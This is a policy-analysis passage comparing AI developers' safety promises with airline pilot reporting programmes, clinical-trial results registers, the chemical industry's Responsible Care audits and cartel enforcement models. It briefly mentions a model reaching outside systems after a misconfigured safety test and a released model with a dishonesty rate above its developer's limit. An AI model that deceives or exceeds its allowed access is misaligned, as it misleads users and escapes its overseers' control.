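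Rory Kay, safety chairman of the union that represented Delta's and Comair's pilots, was sceptical about abolishing renewal. He argued that these programmes depend on trust between particular people, and that this trust has to be rebuilt when others take over. Renewal gives a union a regular chance to object if new managers start treating reports differently.

Both arguments have some merit, and a different default could largely satisfy both. The old terms could stay in force while the parties negotiate, unless one of them formally withdraws. This would probably help most where a programme ends only because talks have run past a deadline. It would have helped less at US Airways, where the parties had already extended the old agreement several times and the union then left partly to gain leverage. A formal withdrawal would at least make it obvious who had ended the programme.

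Neither the eight recommendations nor the revisions the FAA promised in reply would have changed the renewal rule. The U.S. Congress soon considered a House bill, H.R. 3371, with sections on voluntary safety programmes and on a plan for implementing ASAP.

### Did the airlines copy one another?

Bad labour relations explain the four lapses better than imitation does. Flight Safety Foundation linked the lapses to contract negotiations, and each dispute was about what one airline might do to its own pilots. Three of the lapses came within about three months, Delta owned Comair, and the same union represented the pilots at both airlines, which might suggest imitation. But Delta left nearly two years before the others, and none of the airlines or unions is on record as justifying its withdrawal by pointing to another airline's.

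Non-compliance had not become the norm either. The FAA counted 66 agreements covering pilots in January 2009, so most programmes had carried on. Regulators, investigators and safety experts condemned the lapses, and even the airlines and unions involved said they wanted the programmes back. An AeroSafety World editorial (2008) expressed disbelief that American, of all airlines, had let its programme lapse. Because people still condemned these breaches, they should have been easier to reverse than a lapse that a whole industry had come to accept.

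An airline also has good reason to run an ASAP even if no other airline does, because it learns about its own pilots' mistakes and can correct them before they cause a crash. In the earlier example, each of the five firms needed three rivals to take part first. The conditional compliers here were the pilots, who would report only if they expected managers not to punish them. Delta's return may have encouraged US Airways and American to settle, but probably more by setting an example and adding pressure than by changing what they could gain from the programme.

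For AI developers, the closest parallel is reporting within a company. An engineer who misconfigures a safety test and lets a model reach outside systems may be the first person able to say what went wrong. If the company might fire the engineer for the mistake, it may learn of the problem much later. A developer could protect such reports without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and Delta's experience suggests that copying terms that already work elsewhere could save time.

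The case is less useful for getting developers to publish their safety tests. ASAP reports were confidential, so participating airlines did not have to disclose their pilots' errors to customers. The FAA could also offer pilots leniency in exchange for information because it enforced the safety rules. AI developers would have no counterpart to the FAA unless AI incident-reporting rules gave a public body the power to impose penalties and the discretion to waive them.

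## Clinical trial sponsors that did not publish their results

Clinical trials are a closer parallel to publishing AI safety tests than airlines' confidential pilot reports are, because doctors, patients and other researchers need to see the results. A trial's sponsor is the company, university or other organisation that starts it and takes responsibility for it. US and EU rules require many sponsors to post their results on a public register within a year of the trial's end. For years a large share of them did not, and regulators fined nobody. Between 2018 and 2021, a group of UK universities went from posting about half of their overdue results to nearly all of them.

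Rules required sponsors to post results, but regulators enforced them so rarely that sponsors could treat them much as AI developers treat their voluntary promises.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose two equally large trials test the same drug. In one, 20 more patients in every 100 recover with the drug than with a placebo. In the other, the drug makes no difference. Together, the trials suggest that about 10 more patients in every 100 recover with the drug. If the sponsor publishes only the first trial, doctors will think the drug works twice as well as the full evidence suggests, and another team may waste years repeating the unpublished trial.

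This kind of selection is common. *The TrialsTracker* (2016), a paper on an early tool for finding missing results, cites reviews showing that about half of trials went unpublished and that negative results were twice as likely as positive ones to remain unpublished.

The sponsor pays for publication but gets little of the benefit. Someone has to compile tables of participants, outcomes and side effects, sometimes years after the trial team has moved to other work, and publishing a bad result can lower a company's share price. An AI developer that publishes its safety tests is in much the same position.

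Trial sponsors have an ethical duty that AI developers don't have in the same form, because participants took a personal risk to produce the results. Trial results also rarely help anyone cause harm, whereas details of a model's dangerous capabilities could help someone misuse it. And a university that posts its results before other universities do gives them almost no competitive advantage, so sponsors had less need than AI developers to wait for one another.

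### The rules, and how many sponsors followed them

In the US, a 2007 law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national register, within one year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Lawyers and researchers disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing report.

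The European Commission's rule is broader. A 2012 guideline requires sponsors to post results within 12 months of completion for every trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register, except most of the earliest-stage trials. The register covers medicines trials since 2004. Software delays postponed the final deadline for complying to 21 December 2016.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) checked every trial on the EU register in January 2018. Sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their due trials, and non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, for 11.0%. In a random sample of 100 trials with no results on the register, the researchers found results for 46 in journals and for another five in less formal publications.

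The US figures come from *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). Of 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019, sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9%, and for 63.8% when late results are included. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31.4% of its own trials. The overall on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

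In both studies, companies reported results more often than universities, even though they stood to lose more money from a bad result. Sponsors with many trials also had far better reporting rates than those with few. This suggests that much of the non-reporting came from poor administration, not from a wish to hide results. Goldacre and colleagues point out that the sponsor is legally responsible for reporting, but that in practice the job falls to the lead researcher or administrative staff, who may have changed jobs or retired.

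Some companies may still have been hiding results. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company sponsored them. We would expect this if companies rarely forget a deadline but sometimes choose to ignore it. Large AI developers have plenty of administrative staff, so when they don't publish, they are more likely to have chosen not to than to have forgotten.

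### How a tracker finds a missing report

Along with their 2018 study, Goldacre and colleagues launched a website that repeats the check every month. It needs three things from the register:

- **A dated obligation.** The software looks for trials marked as finished in every country and adds 12 months to the completion date, plus a short allowance for the regulator to post the results.
- **An automatic check.** If the trial's entry has no link to results after that date, the trial is overdue.
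- **A named sponsor.** The site ranks sponsors and lists each one's missing trials. Sponsors type their own names into the register, so a person has to recognise that "GSK Ltd" and "GlaxoSmithKline Limited" are the same company.

The list embarrasses sponsors, but it also shows a university exactly which reports it has to find. The US version, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, shows how many days overdue each trial is and how much the government could have collected in fines. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford publishes it and was still updating it in November 2026.

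A tracker of overdue results depends on the entries in the register. Of 11,531 trials that the EU register listed as finished, 3,392 had no completion date, so Goldacre and colleagues could not tell whether results were due. Sponsors had posted results for only 22% of the undated trials that were otherwise eligible. A sponsor could therefore stay off the overdue list by leaving the completion date blank. US law prevents this in principle by making sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

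Deciding which trials the law covers is also hard. In a reply to a petition, the FDA (2024) argued that no algorithm can reliably identify them, because staff have to check confidential documents. DeVito and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out any trial whose status was uncertain. A public list is still useful if it misses some offenders, but a regulator that wants to fine a particular sponsor has to prove that the sponsor broke the law.

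### The letters to UK universities

In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into missing trial results. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than 50 UK universities and other public bodies, asking them to post all missing results of medicines trials on the EU register by that summer. He said a public hearing would follow, where sponsors that had persistently failed to comply would have to explain themselves.

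Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 major universities using the EU tracker. Their table includes these figures:

| University | Results posted / due, October 2018 | Results posted / due, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | 5 / 19 | 93 / 97 |
| Nottingham | 1 / 17 | 51 / 54 |
| Oxford | 21 / 26 | 65 / 78 |
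| Dundee | 50 / 61 | 67 / 68 |
| Cardiff | 2 / 10 | 26 / 36 |
| All 20 universities | 119 / 232 | 737 / 796 |

Keestra and colleagues report a rise from 29% to 91%. These figures are averages of the universities' individual percentages, so a university with one overdue trial counts as much as Dundee with 61. When all the trials are counted together, the rate rose from 51% to 93%.

The number of posted results is more impressive, having risen by 618 in less than three years to more than six times the original total. The number of trials due also more than tripled. Some trials had reached their deadlines in the meantime, but universities had probably also belatedly marked many older trials as finished. If so, the 2018 percentages left out a large part of the backlog.

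Universities changed their written policies much less. On a seven-point scale, the average policy score rose from 2.8 in 2018 to 4.6 in 2020, and six of the 20 universities still had no policy reflecting the duty to post results of medicines trials. Imperial did not change its written policy, but it told the researchers that it now held workshops and sent reminders when results were due. Southampton scored zero in both years but had posted seven of its eight due results by 2021.

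Keestra and colleagues suggest that universities concentrated on clearing old trials before the committee's deadline and did not always fix the cause of the backlog. Their evidence ends in June 2021, so it cannot show whether universities kept up their reporting once the committee was no longer focused on the issue. This has also become harder to check because UK sponsors have been unable to add new trials to the EU register since Brexit, so the EU tracker does not cover their newer trials.

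### Was it the naming or the threat?

The universities' improvement had at least two possible causes, the letters and being named on the tracker. Goldacre and colleagues published the tracker on 12 September 2018, and the first figures for the 20 universities date from 1 October, so nearly all of the tracker's effect would fall in the same period as the letters' effect. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate them.

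The tracker named universities and research institutes across Europe, but the committee wrote only to British ones. Keestra and colleagues cite an assessment of 26 major European research institutions that found an average reporting rate of 28%. These institutions had the same duty to report and were listed on the same tracker, so the tracker alone was probably not enough to cause the British recovery.

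But the two groups also differed in other ways. Together, the British universities had already posted half of their due results before the letters, and campaign groups such as AllTrials and TranspariMED were pressing them during the same period.

The same British universities did much worse on the US register, where by October 2020 they had posted results for only 10.2% of the trials, which were of other kinds. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that universities were improving only on the small minority of trials that the EU rules covered. Because the comparison involves the same universities, it rules out the explanation that they had simply become keener on transparency. It does not isolate the effect of the letters, though, because most of the trials on the US register had no legal reporting duty.

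The committee's inquiry had discussed sanctions, but the letter threatened only a hearing, not a fine. A hearing is still a form of naming, but it also requires someone senior to answer questions in public. An administrator can ignore a website more easily than a vice-chancellor who expects to appear before Parliament.

The committee also gave every university the same deadline. In the experiments with a temporary bonus, starting again at the same time seemed to help groups recover. This may have mattered less here, because each university could post its results without the others' cooperation. The deadline probably helped mainly by turning a duty that staff could always postpone into a task for that spring.

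### What followed the FDA's notices

US law allowed larger penalties. The FDA first sends a sponsor a preliminary notice inviting it to correct the problem voluntarily, and generally waits 30 days before a further review. If the FDA then finds a violation, it issues a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that doesn't act within another 30 days risks a fine, which by 2025 could reach $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres.

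Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* (2026) reports 232 preliminary notices in 13 years, or about 18 a year. DeVito and colleagues found 1,523 overdue trials without results in September 2019, so a sponsor that ignored the law could reasonably expect to receive no notice.

Sponsors that the FDA contacted usually acted. In its 2024 reply, the FDA called preliminary notices "very effective" and said that all five sponsors that had received formal notices by December 2023 had resolved their cases. UAEM, the campaign group of students and researchers that had petitioned the FDA to act more often, agreed that formal notices worked. However, the FDA chose which sponsors to contact, and it closed some cases because the company no longer existed. Cases also moved slowly. For the six sponsors with dates for both a formal notice and a response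 letter on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices, the gap ranged from about three and a half to ten months. As of July 2026, the list recorded no fines.

The notices seem to have changed the behaviour of the sponsors that received them but done little to deter others. UAEM wanted at least 250 preliminary notices a year. The FDA refused to commit to a number, saying that staff had to check each case by hand and had other priorities, but it agreed to publish the notices it sent. Sponsors that receive a preliminary notice have therefore been publicly named since December 2023, which makes it harder to tell from later cases whether sponsors fear the fine or the publicity.

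On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The share in DeVito and colleagues' study was 36%, so reporting may have improved somewhat since 2019, but the two groups of trials differ and the FDA did not say which years its analysis covered. The FDA also counted late results as reported, so its figure does not show how many sponsors met the deadline.

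The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more sponsors, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

Reporting is better where a company still deals regularly with the regulator. When the FDA approves a drug, it may require further studies or agree on them with the company. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), which covers research in JAMA Network Open, reported that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and had published the vast majority of the results. Closer oversight is one likely reason, but these companies also had a product on the market and perhaps more staff than a university department or a failed start-up.

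### Posted results are not always useful

Both trackers count a trial as reported once its results are on the register or, for the US tracker, once the sponsor has submitted them, but they don't assess quality. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2016) found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a test of statistical significance for the first main outcome. A reader might be able to calculate these from the posted tables, but a busy doctor probably won't.

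Still, the registers seem to have avoided the worst kind of token compliance. Their forms have spaces for specific information, including every outcome the sponsor had planned to measure, side effects and the participants' characteristics. Because the original plan is also public, a sponsor can't easily leave out an embarrassing outcome. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research showing that reports on ClinicalTrials.gov were generally good and in many respects more complete than journal articles.

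The FDA told UAEM that readers generally cannot judge a product's safety or effectiveness from one trial's summary alone. That is true, but researchers often combine results from many trials, and missing results can bias their conclusions.

Nobody appears to have checked the quality of the hundreds of reports that the UK universities posted after 2018. Some covered old trials, whose results would have been more useful to doctors if they had appeared on time.

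### What a tracker of AI safety reports would need

Researchers who score AI developers have to search for evidence and judge whether it is adequate. A trial tracker leaves much less room for argument, because the register records most of what it needs. AI disclosure often lacks the equivalent entries:

| What a trial tracker uses | What is often missing for AI models |
|---|---|
| A public register with a number for each trial | A list of models, including updates and versions |
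| Criteria for which trials must report | An agreed test of which models need a report |
| A completion date and a 12-month limit | A triggering event and a deadline |
| A legally responsible sponsor | Usually clear, since developers release models under their own names |
| Standard results fields | A minimum set of tests and findings |

The disputes of 2025 were largely about these gaps. If reports had been due on the first day the public could use a model, anyone could have counted how many days late Google was with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule covering every model a developer sells would have settled whether OpenAI owed a card for GPT-4.1, although it would also require reports on many models that pose little risk.

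A deadline for AI reports would have to be much shorter than a year, since a developer may have replaced a model by then. A report meant to help outsiders decide whether a release is safe needs to appear by the release date.

Automation matters less for an AI tracker. Goldacre and colleagues needed software to check thousands of trials, but one person could keep a list of the leading developers' major models by hand. Getting developers to accept a common definition of which models belong on the list would be harder. A list based on public releases would also miss models that developers use only internally, which may include their most capable ones.

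Trial registers also make missing results visible, which would be harder to copy for AI. Sponsors covered by the US law must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, before anyone knows the outcome, so the entry is there even if the results never appear. AI developers have no general duty to announce a safety test before they run it. A developer could run ten tests and publish only the seven with reassuring results, and its system card would still look complete. To reveal the omission, a register would have to list planned tests as well as models, and developers would have to commit to the list before seeing the results.

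## The chemical industry's safety programme before and after outside audits

A register can show whether a firm has published a report, but checking its other promises usually requires someone to look inside the firm. US chemical manufacturers ran a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, for about 15 years without requiring outside checks, then made audits compulsory for members. Researchers have compared members with non-members in both periods, so the programme offers an unusually direct test of whether audits can repair weak self-regulation.

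### What members promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry started the Responsible Care safety programme soon afterwards. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in the late 1980s. By 2000, the industry had a version of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

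*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes why the companies acted together. The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could lose public trust because of another company's accident.

The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and all had to adopt the programme. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and the transport of chemicals. The codes listed areas to manage but set no targets for results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", with no minimum amount. A company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production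 process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can jointly punish another company.

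Outsiders could not easily check what members were doing either. One of the programme's ten principles was to report chemical hazards promptly to the public, but in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), campaigners reported that over 75% of the chemical companies they called did not answer seven basic questions about the chemicals at their plants.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox could answer this because federal law had required US manufacturers to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They used reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above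 or below that amount.

Members of the programme started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. King and Lenox also looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving. They found a gap in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance, and they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm.

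They also compared the periods before and after the programme began, and found that non-members' yearly cuts in toxic releases were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' were only about two points larger. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade. PCI Magazine's *ACC Recognizes Companies for Responsible Care Efforts* reported the association's later claim that Responsible Care had helped the industry cut emissions by 70%. But an industry-wide fall is poor evidence for the programme if non-members were improving faster.

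### Correcting for who joins

These comparisons are hard to interpret because firms chose whether to belong to the association. The programme would look less effective than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help, and more effective than it was if they joined to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals with this problem by using the fact that a firm joins the programme as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The paper uses differences in the circumstances of a firm's other plants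 to predict membership, then tests whether predicted membership affects pollution at the plant in question. A variable used this way is called an instrument.

The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, because conditions at one plant would then directly affect pollution at the other. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that this rarely happened, though they tested the assumption statistically. Single-plant firms have no other plants to compare, so for the full sample they used other instruments, including whether a firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care began.

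An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme brought no average reduction in pollution per employee. In some calculations, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The final version, published in 2013, used 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That estimate compares members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. Because the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, members' pollution did not necessarily rise by that much. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and method, but neither version found an average benefit.

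### Reputation without the cost

Economists explain results like these by adverse selection and moral hazard. Suppose that the boost to a firm's reputation from membership is worth $2 million a year, and that keeping the programme's promises costs a clean firm $1 million and a dirty firm $5 million. If nobody checks, the dirty firm can join, do nothing and gain $2 million. This is adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the firms its organisers least want as members. The clean firm can also gain an extra $1 million by neglecting its promises after joining, which is moral hazard.

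If the association reliably expelled firms that broke their promises, the clean firm would still gain $1 million by joining and complying, while the dirty firm would stay out. Outsiders could then treat membership as a sign of good conduct. King and Lenox argue that without checks, the programme can work as a "smoke screen" that makes members look alike and protects the worst of them from criticism. Pollution might even increase if a firm relaxes once membership has reduced the pressure on it.

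The evidence that members were dirtier fits this argument, but most of the first participants already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme, so they had not joined for the programme's reputation. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the association afterwards, and no sign that clean firms left to distance themselves from dirty ones.

A programme that attracts dirty firms is also not necessarily a failure, because those firms have the most room to improve. In the example above, strict enforcement keeps the dirty firm out but does not reduce its pollution, unless customers or regulators then put pressure on it for not being a member. The evidence against Responsible Care is that its members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. This comparison may be slightly unfair, since King and Lenox suggest that the programme could have drawn attention to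 non-members and made them improve.

Accident data provide better evidence for the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instruments for membership. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched plants by how likely they were to belong to member companies, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but they found one with both methods, during a period when the programme did not require outside audits.

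A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Firms may have followed the safety codes out of self-interest and used the programme mainly to learn how to follow them. By the same reasoning, AI developers might need little outside checking to keep promises to protect their models from theft, but much more to keep promises to publish unflattering test results.

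### How the association changed the programme

The association first tried voluntary verification. From 1996, members could have peers review their management systems, but these reviewers did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside certification would become compulsory.

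One reason was that the law had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of them in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Companies had begun to distance themselves from a programme that asked for little more than the law did. Criticism probably contributed too. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that the industry resisted his findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining members. According to a federal report he cites, his research with Michael Lenox contributed directly to the improvement. The association responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

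Bulk Transporter's *ACC board authorizes Responsible Care changes* reported that the board planned to start introducing the changes in January 2003. They included new performance measures and would let the public see each member's performance every year. Certification officially began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They then had to renew their certification every three years.

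According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditors read a company's policies and records, observe its workplaces and interview employees. They look for gaps between what the company does and what its own rules and the programme's management standard require. A plant with high emissions can therefore pass if it has a working system for setting and pursuing targets.

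Auditors visit the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. A national accreditation body approves and monitors the audit firms, but member companies appear to choose and pay the firms. The audit firm SAI Global's guide for clients, *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements* (2018), describes how the firm negotiates a contract with the company, invoices it and plans the audits with it. Companies can also choose a version of the certification without annual follow-up audits.

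Passing the audit brought some benefits beyond reputation. The Environmental Protection Agency accepted the certification as meeting the management criteria for Performance Track, one of its own voluntary programmes, according to the EPA's *Performance Track Signs Agreement with ACC & SOCMA*. The consequence of failing is much less clear, because the association says only that companies that do not fulfil their audit obligations are subject to its "Governance process".

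### What happened after the audits began

Two studies tested whether compulsory certification improved members' conduct. Both compared the change among members after 2005 with the change among other chemical plants. If members' emissions had fallen by 20% and non-members' by 15%, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of five percentage points.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and corrected for firms' choice to join. They found no statistically detectable effect on emissions on average. Their preliminary 2013 draft had reported a reduction, but the published analysis did not confirm it. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no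 statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

The audits may still have had some effect despite these results. Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Members also knew from 2002 that certification was coming, and any improvements they made before 2005 would count as part of the period without audits. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first. Still, if compulsory audits had transformed the programme, at least one study should probably have shown it.

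King's article is more optimistic. He cites research from 2005 suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But certification officially began that year, so the research provides little evidence about the effect of compulsory audits. He also reports evidence that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern, which could have happened even if the companies had not become cleaner.

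Similar audits of management systems may have worked better elsewhere. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two studies in which plants with ISO 14001 certification reduced pollution more than plants without it, and a third that found no such benefit.

### Which features of an audit could change conduct

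No study has varied the features of Responsible Care's audits one at a time, so explaining their weak results requires some judgement. An obvious possible reason is their scope, since an auditor who checks only procedures gives a firm no direct reason to improve its results. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above its own limit, such an auditor might have found little wrong, because xAI had run the test and published the score, whereas an auditor who compared results with promises would have had to report a breach.

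An auditor also has less reason to be strict if the firm it audits can hire someone else next time. Accreditation limits this problem by setting minimum standards, but auditors still want to keep their clients. A regulator or an industry body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. How AI companies choose and pay their auditors will matter for the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies accepted outside auditors.

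Publishing the chemical industry association's own figures probably gave neighbours and campaigners few new reasons to complain, because the government already published each plant's toxic releases. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models' safety, so an auditor who published findings could tell outsiders much more. Publishing only whether a company had passed would lose most of that advantage.

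The consequence of failing an audit seems to matter most, since a firm can ignore even an accurate, public finding if nothing follows from it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of US nuclear operators that one study credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could then inspect the plant itself. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

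The institute also benefited from having fewer members than the chemical association and from regulation that limited competition between those members, so one operator had little to gain from another's shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete directly for customers, so it matters more that someone outside the industry decides whether to impose a penalty.

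## What changes when the actors are a few firms: cartels and AI race games

Rivals can sometimes enforce promises by threatening one another, without an outsider to penalise violations. Cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to keep prices high or output low, depend on such threats. They harm customers by raising prices, and most countries ban them. No court will enforce a cartel's agreement, yet some cartels have restored theirs after members broke it.

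### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose two firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each firm earns 3 if both comply with an agreement and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Because the game repeats, each firm can use a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then withholding cooperation for a set time or permanently.

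Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A firm that always complies earns 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). If its rival would retaliate forever, a firm that defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round. Complying is therefore at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

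This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. The threat is also credible, because once both firms are defecting, neither gains by complying alone.

Permanent retaliation rules out recovery, so a group that hopes to restore compliance needs a shorter punishment. If both firms defect for two rounds and then resume complying, the firm that defected first gains 2 from its defection and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. This punishment deters defection if 2*δ* + 2*δ*² ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 0.618. Three rounds of retaliation lower the requirement to about 0.54, while a single round is not enough to deter any firm that values the future less than the present. Agreements that allow recovery therefore need more patient members than those enforced by permanent retaliation.

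Slow detection also raises the minimum *δ* needed for cooperation. If a firm can defect for two rounds before its rival notices, even the threat of permanent retaliation deters it only if *δ* is at least 0.71.

The discount factor includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's but sees only a 50% chance that the competition will still be open by then, its discount factor is 0.45, too low for any of these threats to work. An AI developer that expects one company to gain a decisive lead soon would be in a similar position.

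The number of firms matters too. In the standard model of a price cartel, *n* equal firms share a total profit of 1, so each earns 1/*n* per round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Cheating does not pay if (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, which gives

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain a price cartel is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and about 0.94 for 16, the number of developers that made the Seoul commitments. This is why price cartels are usually easier to sustain with few members. The figures assume that a firm that breaks the agreement captures the whole market. They are not estimates for AI safety promises, because a developer that skips a safety report does not.

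### Price wars when nobody is sure who cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members, unlike the firms discussed so far, cannot see what their rivals do. Each firm sees only the market price, which may fall because a rival has secretly sold more than agreed or because demand is weak. The firms cooperate while the price stays above an agreed level. If it drops below that level, they all compete for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating.

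In this model nobody cheats, but price wars still happen. Suppose the two firms above have a discount factor of 0.9, and a low price appears in one round out of ten when both comply and in six out of ten when one secretly cheats. If the firms could observe cheating directly, two rounds of retaliation would deter it. Because they see only the price, they need four. A low price then starts a price war after ten cooperative rounds on average, so they spend four rounds out of every 14 punishing cheating that never happened. Their average earnings fall from 3 to about 2.4. They can't forgive low prices that they believe are bad luck, because each could then cheat without being punished.

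Incident reporting has the same problem. If rivals retaliated whenever a firm stopped reporting incidents, they would often punish an honest firm that had none to report, but if they never retaliated, firms could safely hide incidents. Rivals can much more easily retaliate fairly over a missing system card, because they can see whether a firm has published one.

Economists have tested Green and Porter's theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of US railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s, before federal law banned such agreements. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the movements in prices and shipments. He rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which the railroads switched between collusion and competition.

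This result does not show what caused the switches. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared two theories of price wars, looked for signs of secret price cuts, and found "some support" for Green and Porter's. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, not ordinary demand cycles, triggered the cartel's unstable periods. That fits Green and Porter's theory fairly well, since firms are unlikely to mistake an expected fall in demand for cheating.

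Other research suggests that the railroads also had simpler problems. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the entry of new firms, demand shocks, and the approach of the Great Lakes shipping season. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads' cartel, which repeatedly broke down and had to be renegotiated, with the express companies' cartel of the same period, which never broke down. The railroads had large debts, while the express companies were creditors, and the paper argues that heavily indebted firms find it harder to maintain an agreement. An AI developer that urgently needs revenue might also find it harder to give up an immediate gain.

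Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* provides evidence from outside transport, using the records of a bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914. It finds that the cartel's success depended on several of the factors in these models, including the discount rate, the information firms had, what they expected of one another, and their ability to design rewards and punishments.

### Meetings, audits and compensation

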